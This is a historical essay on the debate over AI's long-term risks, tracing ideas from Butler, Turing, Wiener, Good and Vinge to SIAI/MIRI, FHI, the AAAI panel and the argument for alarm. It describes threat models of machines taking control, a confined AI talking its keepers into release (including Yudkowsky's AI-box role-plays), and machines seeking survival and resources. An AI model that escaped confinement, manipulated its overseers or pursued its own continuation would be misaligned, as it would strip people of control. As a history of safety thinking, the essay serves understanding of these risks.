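# The debate over AI's long-term consequences since the early 2010s: its history and the sources of alarm and dismissal

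## What is the debate about, and what had been said before 2000?

The debate over the long-term consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) is about whether machines could one day end or permanently damage human civilisation, and what people should do in the meantime. It became a public argument in the 2010s, first among scientists, philosophers and company founders and later among politicians and voters. Most of the central ideas were already in print by 1993, and one dates from 1863.

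The debate is about whether machines will come to exceed human ability in general or only at particular tasks, if in general, how soon, and whether people could still control machines more capable than themselves. It is also about what governments and companies should do now, while nobody can answer those questions with confidence. Doubters need only one good objection, and they have raised different ones. Some think that no machine will ever match a person. Others accept that one will, but only centuries from now, and see nothing useful to do about it yet. Even two people who both put the chance of disaster at one in a hundred can disagree about how much to spend on preventing it.

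Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans across most intellectual tasks, though definitions vary and the older writers discussed here did not use the term. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in practically every field. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, which people could survive and still have no say in their own future. An intelligence explosion is the rapid rise in machine ability that would follow if machines could design better machines. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. Burden (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, defines it a little differently, as behaviour that accords with the values of a particular person, an institution or humanity as a whole, so a system could be perfectly aligned with one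 person and dangerous to everybody else.

### The warnings, from Butler to Vinge

In June 1863 Samuel Butler, an English sheep farmer in New Zealand who later became a well-known novelist, published a letter in The Press, a Christchurch newspaper, under the name Cellarius. The letter, *Darwin Among the Machines*, applied the theory of evolution to machinery. Butler argued that people keep and improve the machines that serve them, so human use does for machines what natural selection does for animals. In time, he wrote, machines would acquire a self-regulating power that would be to them what intellect has been to us, and people would find themselves the inferior race. In his account, people bring this about by following their own interest, without any machine having to rebel.

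In the middle of the letter, Butler expects people to become to machines what the horse and the dog are to people. He thinks people would probably be better off, since the machines would depend on them for their own reproduction and repair. Later readers tend to remember the much harsher ending, where he calls for the destruction of every machine. It is hard to say how seriously he meant any of it, as the letter also contains a joke about a fertile union between two steam engines.

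Alan Turing, the British mathematician whose work laid much of the groundwork for computer science, applied the idea to computers rather than steam engines. Turing (1951), in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme, mostly argued against the common belief that nobody can make a machine that thinks for them. He described ways a machine might learn, and discussed the consequences only at the end. Once machine thinking had started, he said, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", and at some stage people should expect the machines to take control. He pointed to *Erewhon*, the 1872 novel into which Butler had worked his letter. Turing added the idea that the change would be fast, since a machine that learns need not wait for generations of people to improve it.

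In 1951, Turing also said that people would feel "greatly humbled" as a species even if they could keep control by cutting the machines' power when it mattered (quoted in Wilks, 2019, *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*).

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), gave a reason why control might fail even if the machine did exactly as instructed. His argument in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) began with working checkers programs. Such a program scored each possible move by weighing features of the position, such as the number of pieces and their mobility. It then reviewed past games and adjusted the weights to fit the games that had been won. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it could beat its programmer.

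Wiener rejected the common claim that nothing comes out of a machine except what somebody put in. He also thought a fast machine might do damage before its operators understood what it was doing. He gave the example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, which could bankrupt its owner by making unsaleable bottles before he learned that he should have stopped six months earlier. In another example, a machine that had learned strategy from a war game might choose a plan that won on points but lost the country, if the game's rules for victory did not match what the country wanted. Wiener wrote that anyone who cannot interfere with a machine once it has started had better be sure that its purpose is "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

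This is what is now called the alignment problem, and it does not depend on superintelligence. Wiener expected the brain to stay ahead of the machine at some level for a long time. His evidence was uneven. The checkers programs showed that a machine could outplay its maker, but in a game with an exactly stated goal. For machines that pursue the wrong goal, he had only thought experiments and old stories, such as the sorcerer's apprentice and the monkey's paw.

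The statistician Irving John Good, who had worked with Turing during the war, described the mechanism that later writers took up most. He first set it out in a lecture at IBM, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959). Good predicted that once somebody had built a good enough machine, at a cost of perhaps $100 million, it could design a better one, and "at this point an 'explosion' will clearly occur". He thought that whether the result was Utopia or the extermination of the human race would depend on the machines, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings. He favoured work on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers, because it would lengthen the transition and give people time to adapt.

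His best-known version came six years later in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), which opens with the statement that the survival of man depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. By this Good means a machine that is far better than even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design better machines, which could design still better ones. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

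The first step of Good's argument is sound, because a machine defined as better than everybody at everything is also better at designing machines. The explosion also requires that each improvement make the next one easy enough to keep the process going. If design problems get harder faster than the designers get cleverer, progress slows down. Good called the explosion unquestionable but did not defend this premise. The mathematician John von Neumann had been more careful in lectures he gave in 1949. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early ideas about the danger, quotes them at some length. Von Neumann said that machines below a critical size of complexity can build only simpler machines, but that above this size the process can become explosive if somebody arranges it properly.

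Good's proviso makes human control depend on advice from the machine, but a machine that gives honest advice on how to restrain it is already under control in the way that matters most. Good did not elaborate, and people who quote him have sometimes left the proviso out. The *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on these dangers, ends the quotation just before it. The omission is odd for an organisation with that purpose, because the proviso is the only warning in the passage. But Good's opening sentence about survival counts against reading him as simply predicting doom. He valued the machine at a "megakeynes", a million times the worth to the world of the economist John Maynard Keynes, and added that he was unsure whether the value was positive or negative.

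In 1970 Good returned to the subject of safeguards. People had suggested being ready to switch off the power, much as Turing had. In a passage that Muehlhauser reproduces, Good replied that the machine could recommend its own operators, see that they were well paid, and later replace them with robots. He concluded that people would need to watch its "motivation", as they do with politicians. He also argued that even if the chance of such a machine arriving soon was small, the repercussions would be so large that it was not too early to consider them, an argument that recurs throughout the later debate.

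Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave the prospect its popular name and argued that nobody could stop it. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, written for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, Vinge (1993) borrowed the word "singularity" from a remark of von Neumann's and used it for the point at which intelligence greater than ours starts to drive progress and the old models of the future stop working. He wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

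Vinge took up three ways of keeping control and rejected each:

- **Confinement.** Imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than you do. Over years of your own time you could surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set you free.
- **Built-in rules.** Rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less able than its unrestricted rivals, and competition would favour the rivals.
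- **Bans.** Every advance in automation brings such economic and military advantage that a law against it only ensures that somebody else gets there first.

The argument about confinement assumes that the machine wants to escape and that its keepers act on what it tells them. Vinge based the argument about bans on a general view of human competition and gave no examples of bans that had failed. That argument was not wholly new either, since Muehlhauser found a similar claim about rival nations in a 1966 text by Cade. Still, where Good had asked what aim to give the machine, Vinge asked whether anyone in a race would accept the disadvantages of giving it a safe one. He listed the physical extinction of the human race as one possible outcome, and perhaps not the most frightening.

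Vinge also said what would prove him wrong. If the philosopher John Searle or the physicist Roger Penrose was right that machines cannot have minds, or if single neurons compute far more than most people believed, there might never be a singularity. In that case, he expected hardware progress to level off in the early 2000s.

### The hopeful version

Others welcomed the same prospect. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, expected machines to equal humans within forty years when he published *Mind Children* (1988). *Superhumanism*, the journalist Charles Platt's profile of him, gives the date as 2040, after which robots would displace people as the dominant form of life. Moravec was not worried, because he thought the robots would love us and saw little to recommend further millennia of "the same old human soap opera".

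In a passage from his 1988 book that Muehlhauser quotes, Moravec wrote that intelligent machines threaten our existence, and that even machines only as clever as people would have enormous advantages in competition. But he thought there was very little choice about building them, because a deadly virus or a large asteroid would arrive sooner or later, and a more competent culture would have a better chance of dealing with it. Good made a similar argument in the opening sentence of his 1965 paper.

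The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the optimistic forecast to a wide audience with *The Age of Spiritual Machines* in 1999. The Christian Science Monitor's review, *'Human' machines*, listed among his predictions a $1,000 computer with the processing power of a human brain by 2020 to 2025, and neural implants in most people during the 2020s. MIT Technology Review's interview *The Story of the 21st Century* (2000) promised to tell readers how to scan their minds into a computer and live forever. Burden records that Kurzweil later predicted the singularity for 2045.

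Hope and alarm here rest on the same reasoning and partly on the same figures. As a researcher at Stanford in the 1970s, Moravec disagreed with John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, who held that existing computers lacked only the right programs. In the preface to his 1998 book, Moravec recalls that computer vision convinced him otherwise. A robot's single glimpse held a million points, and full stereoscopic matching of two views took hours. In his view, computers lacked power, and anyone could plot the trend to see when they would have enough. Vinge based his dates largely on this hardware trend and cited *Mind Children* for it, and Moravec put Vinge's essay on his website.

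So a flaw in the hardware argument would damage both forecasts equally, and the argument was open to doubt. At a workshop in 1992, according to Vinge, most participants accepted Moravec's estimate that computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years. A minority suspected that computers fell short of the brain by a factor of as much as ten billion. Even with enough power, researchers would still need to know how to use it, as McCarthy had argued.

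The hopeful and the alarmed disagreed mostly about who counts as "us". Moravec regarded the machines as humanity's children, so he did not see their taking over as a catastrophe, but for someone who cares about human beings as they now are, it would be an existential one. Kurzweil expected people to merge with the machines, so nobody would be displaced. Vinge was drawn to both the hopeful and the alarmed views. He thought immortality and a golden age possible, but doubted that the result would fit ordinary ideas of good and evil. The astronomer Martin Rees saw little difference between the two camps. Burden reports that he placed Vinge and Kurzweil together at the edge of "the visionary fringe", or beyond it, and likened belief in the singularity to belief in the Rapture.

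### Why no research field followed

These texts were scattered remarks at the time. They look like a tradition when read in sequence, but that sequence is partly the work of later admirers. When a reader complained that Muehlhauser's timeline left out the sceptics, Muehlhauser asked for any criticism of the intelligence explosion from before 1993, and the exchange produced none. There was at least one mild criticism. In a note to Good's essay *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), an editor objected that some scientific problems might be so hard that even a very good artificial intelligence would make slow progress on them. Nobody seems to have pursued that objection or the idea it was aimed at.

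One reason is where the warnings appeared. Turing's came at the end of a radio talk about something else. Only about four of the nearly sixty pages in Good's 1965 paper discuss the ultraintelligent machine and its value; most of the rest present a theory of how the brain stores and recalls meaning. Good found it curious that the warning came up so seldom outside science fiction. Leading AI researchers could also share the worry without changing their work. *The Mind of the Machine* quotes Marvin Minsky of MIT, who thought it unreasonable to expect machines to reach nearly human intelligence and then stop, and who left open whether anyone could keep control of them.

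Researchers also had little to work on. Burden describes the ideas of this period as purely speculative, with neither a formal framework nor observations to support them. "Give the machine the aim of serving human beings" is good advice, but nobody could state that aim precisely enough to prove anything about it, and the machines of the time, such as the checkers programs that impressed Wiener, were harmless and too limited to test it on. Forecasts also kept failing. In 1962 Good guessed that the intelligence explosion would come in 1978, and three years later he thought an ultraintelligent machine more likely than not before 2000. During the AI winters, periods of disappointment and lost funding, worrying about AI's success looked premature.

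Finally, studying the problem was nobody's job. Butler had offered his subject "gratis" to the local Philosophical Society. More than a century later, Good (1970), in *Some future social repercussions of computers*, suggested founding an association to deal with the dangers and hoped that people would have discussed the safeguards thoroughly by 1980. The first institute devoted to the problem opened in 2000.

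## What revived the question between 2000 and 2014?

The founders of the first institute, which opened in 2000, wanted to build a superhuman machine, and preventing disaster became their main purpose only later. They belonged to a small network of writers, philosophers and donors who kept discussing the question for more than a decade with very little money, while most AI researchers ignored them. Between 2012 and 2014, machine-learning researchers showed that an old method worked far better than almost anyone had expected. Large companies spent heavily to acquire it, and many more people began to ask where it might lead.

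### From building the machine to making it safe

In April 2000 Bill Joy, the co-founder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, published an essay in Wired called "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". In a reply that July, Karin (2000), the director of a US supercomputing partnership, described Joy as worried about whether humanity would have a future, given the destructive possibilities of genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. Joy also co-chaired the President's advisory committee on information technology, which made him hard to dismiss as an outsider. Karin noted the "buzz" around the essay, and Joy repeated his concerns at Aspen Institute forums and on CNN. He wanted scientists to give up the most dangerous lines of research. But the essay led to no lasting organisation, and intelligent machines were only part of its subject.

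Others with the same fear of nanotechnology wanted to speed up the development of AI. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (1999), then 20 and self-taught, called nanotechnology the technology most likely to wipe out the human race, and argued that people should create a superhuman AI before anyone could fight a war with nanotechnology. His plan called for a "seed AI", a program that starts out less able than a person and sets off Good's intelligence explosion by redesigning itself. The target date was 2010, or preferably 2005. Yudkowsky also expected governments to interfere, and advised supporters to be ready to oppose or evade AI regulation. The institute that grew out of this plan now campaigns for an international halt to the development of superhuman AI.

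Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI) in July 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, who provided the early money. It became MIRI in 2013. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, until 2006 the institute stated on its tax forms that its purpose was to create a "Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". "Friendly" meant broadly benevolent towards humanity. In 2000, Yudkowsky forecast that the institute would create such an AI in five to twenty years, and probably in eight to ten, according to a later forum post, *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo*.

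Burden finds it unclear exactly when the institute stopped trying to speed AI up. Yudkowsky dates his own change of mind to late 2002. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (Yudkowsky, 2008), he recalls looking back at the designs he had proposed in 1997 and realising what they would have done, so far as they were coherent enough to do anything. He had accepted that nanotechnology might kill everyone, but had never really believed that a superintelligence could turn out badly. He now concluded that nobody should proceed without positive knowledge that it was safe. He was describing his own conversion six years later, so the details deserve some caution. The institute changed more slowly. In 2007 its stated purpose was still to develop "safe" and "stable" AGI, and in 2008 it gave a grant to OpenCog, an open-source project to build AGI. Its tax forms did not mention humanity's survival until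 2010. By 2013 its stated purpose was to make sure that smarter-than-human intelligence had a positive impact, and building such a machine had dropped to last on the list, to be done "as necessary".

In the comments under Yudkowsky's 2008 post, a reader whom another commenter addressed as Shane Legg objected to trying to solve safety before having a concrete design. He argued that anyone who did so would probably miss important things and would probably finish after somebody else had built the first powerful AGI. Two years later Legg co-founded DeepMind, a London company that aimed to build AGI.

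SIAI was small, and a few rich people kept it going. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, matched $100,000 of other people's donations in the winter of 2005–06 and joined its board of advisers. *SIAI* (2011), an outsider's examination of its tax filings, lists three large gifts for 2007: $125,000 from Thiel, about $123,000 from Robert Zahra and $75,000 from Brian Cartmell. The examiner had expected many small donors but still decided to give money himself. In early 2011, when the charity evaluator GiveWell (2011) asked about its finances, SIAI's staff put spending at about $500,000 a year. SIAI had raised $500,000 to $700,000 over the previous year, and $250,000 of that, between a third and a half, came from Thiel. By then Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who had co-founded Skype, was also giving, and he and Edwin Evans matched donations of up to $125,000 that winter.

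The institute had also lost $118,803 to theft in 2009, a large sum for an organisation of its size. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) explained why GiveWell did not plan to recommend the institute to donors. Luke Muehlhauser, by then its executive director, read a draft and largely agreed with the criticism of the institute's past competence. He thought other complaints were mistaken, but admitted that the institute had never answered them in clear writing.

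### The forums, Oxford and Cambridge

Much of the discussion took place online. The mailing list SL4 began in February 2000, and its subscribers discussed superintelligence and existential risk before any university had a centre for either. Between 2002 and 2005, Yudkowsky used a role-playing game to test Vinge's argument about confinement. He played a locked-up AI and another person played its keeper. In all three games that Timelines lists, the keeper let the AI out. Because a human played the AI, the games are weak evidence about machines, but they do count against the assumption that a determined keeper can simply refuse.

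The blog Overcoming Bias followed in November 2006, with the economist Robin Hanson as its main author alongside Yudkowsky. In February 2009 Yudkowsky used his posts there to start LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and its errors. LessWrong also brought recruits to SIAI, which reported in its account of 2009 that many of its visiting fellows had first heard of the institute through the forum. The circle was small enough that the same people kept reappearing. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, joined a 2011 phone call in which Karnofsky and Tallinn discussed SIAI's work.

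The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) made the subject respectable at a university. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it at Oxford in 2005, at first for only three years, to study what he called "big-picture questions". James Martin, who had made his fortune writing and lecturing about computing, had just given Oxford more than £70 million, its largest donation until then. A small portion of this paid for the institute, according to *The Misfit Prodigy*, a profile of Bostrom. Anders Sandberg, who worked there for most of its existence, finds it surprising that the institute started at all. In *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), he explains that academic funders like a subject with prestige, a track record and a home discipline, and this one had none. He warns that his history is not unbiased.

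In its early years FHI had only three salaried researchers besides its director, and they spent much of their time on other work because it brought in funding. The first big project, with European Union funding, was about the ethics of improving human abilities. AI was one topic among several at the institute's 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks, where Yudkowsky spoke. It became central almost by accident, after Bostrom began a book on existential risk in general in 2009. The chapter on AI grew until it became a book of its own, *Superintelligence*, which appeared in 2014.

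By then the institute had grown to twelve staff and a budget of about £700,000 a year. These figures come from *A conversation with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh on 24 April 2014* (Beckstead, 2014), in which a colleague who declared his own likely bias interviewed FHI's academic manager. More than 80 per cent of the money came from industry and academic funders through two large projects. The Oxford Martin School's *The Future of Humanity Institute* dates the end of the School's direct funding to 2012. One private donor, Alexander Tamas, paid for a fellowship in AI safety. SIAI therefore fits the common picture of a field dependent on technology millionaires much better than FHI does.

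Tallinn, Martin Rees and the philosopher Huw Price founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge in 2012. Rees had placed Vinge and Kurzweil at the edge of the visionary fringe, but thinking the singularity far-fetched did not rule out wanting it studied, and he had long worried about other ways technology might end civilisation. For its first two years the centre was mostly a list of distinguished names. Beckstead learned that in April 2014 it had £60,000 of seed money from Tallinn, some of it already spent, another £24,000, and a promise of £50,000 a year for three years. The founders all had other full-time jobs. The European Research Council had narrowly turned down a large proposal, and research had not begun.

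### The profession takes a first look

AI researchers made their first formal assessment of the long-term risks in 2008 and 2009. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), set up a panel and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI lists 25 members, including the chairs. They were established scientists, among them Tom Mitchell, Barbara Grosz, Sebastian Thrun, Andrew Ng and the British cognitive scientist Margaret Boden. The panel included nobody from SIAI or FHI. Under its terms of reference, which named Good and Vinge, the panel was to respond to concerns about losing control of intelligent machines. After months of email and phone calls, 19 members met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had agreed on rules for recombinant DNA in 1975.

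Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported overall scepticism about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and any large-scale loss of control. They played down the comparison with the biologists' 1975 meeting at Asilomar, because the biologists had faced sudden and urgent developments, whereas AI researchers openly called their own progress somewhat disappointing. They wrote that they had chosen Asilomar mainly because it is "a fabulous place for a reflective meeting". The group that dealt with long-term risk suggested telling the public how unlikely the radical outcomes were and turning attention to shorter-term problems. Other groups discussed some of these problems, including privacy, legal liability and criminals' use of AI to write better malware.

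The panel also wanted more research on how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex systems, and some members wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion". These requests are hard to reconcile with the plan to reassure the public. If the members did not yet agree on what an intelligence explosion was, they had little basis for calling it unlikely. The interim report gives no estimate and almost no argument to support that claim, but it is a useful record of what a group of leading researchers believed at the time.

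They did not all agree. David McAllester chaired the group on pace and control, which advised reassurance. A few months later, in Computational Complexity's *The Singularity* (2009), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow described a conversation in which McAllester said that machines would definitely out-think humans eventually, and could do so within a couple of decades. McAllester also expected a "chain reaction", another name for Good's intelligence explosion, though nothing in the chairs' summary indicates that he did.

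Some members of the panel worried that machines might outsmart people, but the panel as a whole was more worried about public alarm. The press reversed that emphasis. In July 2009, before the interim report came out, the New York Times ran a front-page article headed "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man". Fortnow, who expected no singularity, thought the article read like bad science fiction.

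The panel's one lasting product was a study of AI's effects at Stanford. Horvitz, who set up the study, traces it to the panel in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (2014).

### The old method that started to work

Three years after Asilomar, progress stopped being disappointing. In the autumn of 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a neural network in the ImageNet competition, in which programs sorted photographs into a thousand categories, with five guesses for each photograph. The Toronto network missed the right answer about 15 per cent of the time, and the best rival about 26 per cent. The usual margin between competitors was a point or two, so the gap was too large to put down to luck.

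A neural network is a stack of layers of simple units. Each unit adds up the numbers it receives from the layer below, giving some more weight than others, and passes on a result. To train the network, researchers show it a picture, compare its output with the correct label, and adjust every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. They repeat this over more than a million pictures. "Deep" learning means there are many layers. The checkers programs that impressed Wiener had only a handful of weights, on features a programmer had picked out, while the Toronto network had about 60 million and learned its own features.

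The idea was decades old, but computing power and labelled data had become more plentiful, and both kept growing. According to Burden, the computing power used to train leading systems had previously doubled roughly every two years. For the period after 2012, his chapter gives two conflicting figures: a doubling every 3.4 months in the text, and every 5.7 months until about 2015 in a chart from later research. Over two years, the slower rate multiplies computing power by about 18 and the faster one by more than 130, compared with a factor of 2 under the old trend.

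Companies moved quickly to hire neural-network researchers and buy their start-ups. Google bought the Toronto group's tiny start-up in 2013. Facebook hired Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, to run a new laboratory at the end of that year, and in 2014 the Chinese search company Baidu hired Andrew Ng, who had sat on the AAAI panel. In January 2014 Google bought DeepMind for between $400 million and $650 million, according to press reports. Even the lower figure was 800 times what SIAI spent in 2011. DeepMind had little to sell, but it had trained networks to play Atari video games using only the screen image and the score.

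DeepMind's founders made the sale to Google conditional on an ethics board to oversee the use of their technology. Google agreed but did not announce who sat on the board, so outsiders could not tell what, if anything, it did. The agreement is still evidence that the founders of a leading AI company thought the long-term danger serious enough to bargain over, and that one of the world's richest companies was willing to accept their condition to buy DeepMind.

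In *Intelligence Explosion*, the slides for a later talk, Selman explained why researchers' opinions had shifted since he co-chaired the panel. In 2009 the members had seen no great urgency and had felt that the warnings, which came from outside the field, were alarmist. Five years later a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently, mainly because machines were beginning to see and hear. For fifty years researchers had written programs for planning and reasoning, assuming that somebody would supply the perception. Selman said that Stanley, the robot car Stanford University entered in a desert race in 2005, drove around "blind". With working perception, engineers could connect those older techniques to the real world. He also pointed to commercial interest from Google, Facebook and Baidu on an unprecedented scale.

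Selman counted deep learning as support for Moravec's view that AI had mainly lacked computing power. It does support that view, but only partly, because the networks also needed huge collections of labelled pictures and some new training techniques. The important change for the old question was that AI's limits now looked more like a shortage of hardware and data, which companies can buy, than a shortage of ideas, which nobody can schedule. The same method also worked on speech, pictures and games, so it was easier to imagine it working on nearly everything.

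The results of 2012 to 2014 bore on how soon highly capable machines might arrive, but they gave very little evidence about whether people could control such machines. They also did not show that machines were dangerous. A network that labels photographs has no plans, and it fails in the ways that software usually fails.

### Did the boom create the debate?

The deep learning boom made the public want to read about AI's dangers, but people had thought of those dangers earlier, and most of what the public read in 2014 predated the boom. Yudkowsky had turned to safety in 2002, ten years before the ImageNet result. He wrote his chapters for the Oxford volume *Global Catastrophic Risks* in 2005, and papers by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the philosopher David Chalmers had added to the argument by 2010. The third edition of the field's standard textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter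 Norvig, mentioned Friendly AI and cited Yudkowsky in December 2009. FHI gave an early manuscript of *Superintelligence* to attendees at its conference in January 2011, more than a year and a half before the ImageNet result.

Donors' money is harder to separate from the arguments, because some of it came first. Thiel began giving to SIAI three years after Yudkowsky changed his mind, so his money did not cause the change. But Martin's gift gave Bostrom and his colleagues years of paid time before the AI chapter existed, and without the gift the book might never have appeared. Good had much the same idea in 1965, but nobody paid him to develop it, and it stayed at a few pages. Corporate money is easier to separate, because companies made their big purchases after the results and the main arguments had appeared.

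Before 2012 the arguments had an audience among the public but not in the AI profession. Joy attracted attention in 2000, the AAAI panel made the front page in 2009, and SIAI's annual Singularity Summit drew articles in Time and the Guardian. In 2009 leading AI researchers considered the intelligence explosion and found no cause for urgency. By about 2014 many had changed their minds, and both chairs of the panel later signed an open letter on AI safety from the Future of Life Institute. Selman attributes the change to technical and commercial developments, not new arguments from Oxford or Berkeley. But his is only one account, and the network had also been trying to persuade researchers. Ó hÉigeartaigh credited FHI's efforts with drawing in Russell, who gave the keynote at FHI's September 2013 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI.

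The network also influenced the boom. People who took superintelligence seriously, some of them because they feared it, helped start DeepMind, one of the companies that made it look closer. Demis Hassabis, who had just founded the company with Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, spoke at the January 2011 Oxford conference where Bostrom's draft circulated. DeepMind's early investors included Thiel and Tallinn, the donors who kept SIAI running.

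They did not foresee how it would come closer, and neither did the AAAI panel. In 1999 Yudkowsky had written that building a mind was not a matter of "a few simple reductive principles and a lot of hardware". He expected brilliant programmers to design it by hand, and the machine to then rewrite its own code. Deep learning was much nearer to the approach he had ruled out. It brought the old arguments an audience, though their authors had mostly had a different kind of machine in mind.

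## What is the argument for alarm, and who built it?

People who took up the question during the deep learning boom met an argument that was already nearly complete. A few writers had assembled it between 2007 and 2014, partly from pieces that Wiener and Good left in the 1960s. In full it has seven premises:

1. People will build machines as intelligent as themselves, and soon afterwards machines that are more intelligent. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, gave this step a careful defence.
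2. Those machines will design better ones, until some are far beyond any human. This is Good's intelligence explosion, which Chalmers restated more exactly.
3. Almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, named this the orthogonality thesis.
4. Machines with very different goals would seek the same means, such as survival and resources. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, made the case, and Bostrom called it instrumental convergence.
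5. People do not know how to give a machine exactly the goal they have in mind. Wiener saw the difficulty in 1960, and Stuart Russell made it the centre of the argument in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*.
6. A capable enough machine with the wrong goal could take control from humanity permanently. Bostrom argued this at length in *Superintelligence* (2014).
7. The loss of all future generations would be so great that even a small chance of it matters. This moral premise comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, and Bostrom applied it to new technology.

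Some versions do without the intelligence explosion, and one from 2025 also does without machines that seek power.

### From human level to superintelligence

Chalmers, best known for his work on consciousness, set out the argument in steps so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to name the step they rejected. He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the cleverest person, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the cleverest person as that person is beyond a mouse. He argued that there will be AI within centuries, AI+ within decades of that, and AI++ within a few decades more. Each step holds only if no "defeaters", such as a nuclear war or a ban on the research, stop intelligent systems from using their ability to create others. In 2010 he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years, but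 he thought it more likely than not before 2100.

Chalmers had two arguments for the first step. The first was that the brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to copy its workings closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second was that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so designers who have foresight should manage it faster. Bostrom and his colleague Carl Shulman found a weakness in the argument from evolution. Intelligent beings will always find that evolution produced them, even if that happens on hardly any planets, so our own existence is poor evidence that intelligence evolves easily. Chalmers took this seriously enough to rest his case mainly on the brain. He measured intelligence by behaviour, so his argument didn't depend on rebutting Searle and others, who hold that a simulated brain might have no mind, because a machine that outperforms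 everybody would transform the world whether or not it is conscious.

Getting from human-level AI to AI+, meaning AI more intelligent than humans, depends on whether the method that produced the first can be improved. People already produce human-level intelligence by having children, but Chalmers remarked that better sex would not make the babies geniuses. Engineers can usually improve a program or training method after it first succeeds.

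The step to AI++ depends on every machine being able to build a successor that is more intelligent than itself by at least some fixed proportion. Enough repetitions then lead to any level of intelligence. Behind this is an assumption Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, that more intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation improves on the last by 10 per cent, a hundred generations multiply the starting level by more than 13,000. But if the gain halves each time, from 10 per cent to 5, then 2.5 and so on, the total improvement never reaches 22 per cent.

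Diminishing returns are therefore the best objection to the intelligence explosion. Chalmers replied that small differences between designers can make large differences to what they design. His example was Turing, who helped to produce the computer, while an average person produces nothing comparable. But one example cannot establish a general law, and Turing built on other people's work. Chalmers also thought that speed might make up for a shortfall in quality. If machines double their own speed every two years of their working time, the first doubling takes two calendar years, the next one year and the next six months, so all the doublings fit into four years. Physical limits would stop the doubling, but perhaps only after the machines had far surpassed people.

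The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published 26 commentaries on the paper, and Chalmers answered them in *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012). By his count, about four thought a singularity likely, eleven were sympathetic, three were mildly sceptical and seven rejected the idea outright. The contributors were invited, so these numbers don't indicate wider opinion. Only three of those seven addressed his premises in detail. One of them, the AI researcher Drew McDermott, objected that a series of ever smaller improvements runs into a limit. Chalmers replied that his definitions required a minimum improvement at every step. This answers the formal objection but doesn't show that real machines would keep achieving that minimum. Chalmers admitted that he had no knockdown argument, and was mildly disappointed that no commentator had concentrated on the proportionality thesis.

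A teacher in the audience at Berkeley gave him a parody of Good's argument. In it, a superteacher is someone who surpasses every existing teacher at every teaching activity. Training teachers is one of those activities, so a superteacher could train still better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Nobody expects one, probably because pupils' brains limit what even the best teacher can achieve. Good's argument has the same form as the parody, so its form can't make it convincing. Machines may have no such limit nearby, but that claim needs its own evidence.

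Chalmers considered human or machine reluctance the thing most likely to prevent superintelligence. When he asked staff and cadets at the West Point military academy whether the US government might stop the research, they agreed that it would not, because a foreign power would then develop superintelligence first. Vinge had given much the same reason in 1993.

The argument so far does not show that superintelligence would be dangerous. Chalmers listed the end of poverty and a cure for every known disease among its possible outcomes, along with the end of the human race. The case for alarm depends on what such machines would try to do.

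### Why a cleverer machine need not be a kinder one

*Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (Yudkowsky, 2008), a chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, argued that people guess at a machine's motives by imagining a person. Yudkowsky illustrated this with old magazine covers on which a giant insect-like alien carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artist treated attractiveness as a property of the woman herself, forgetting that such a creature would not see it. People make the same mistake when they assume that an intelligent machine will be benevolent, or that it will resent its masters. Yudkowsky expected it to be indifferent to people, and thought it could kill them without hating them because they are made of atoms it could use for something else.

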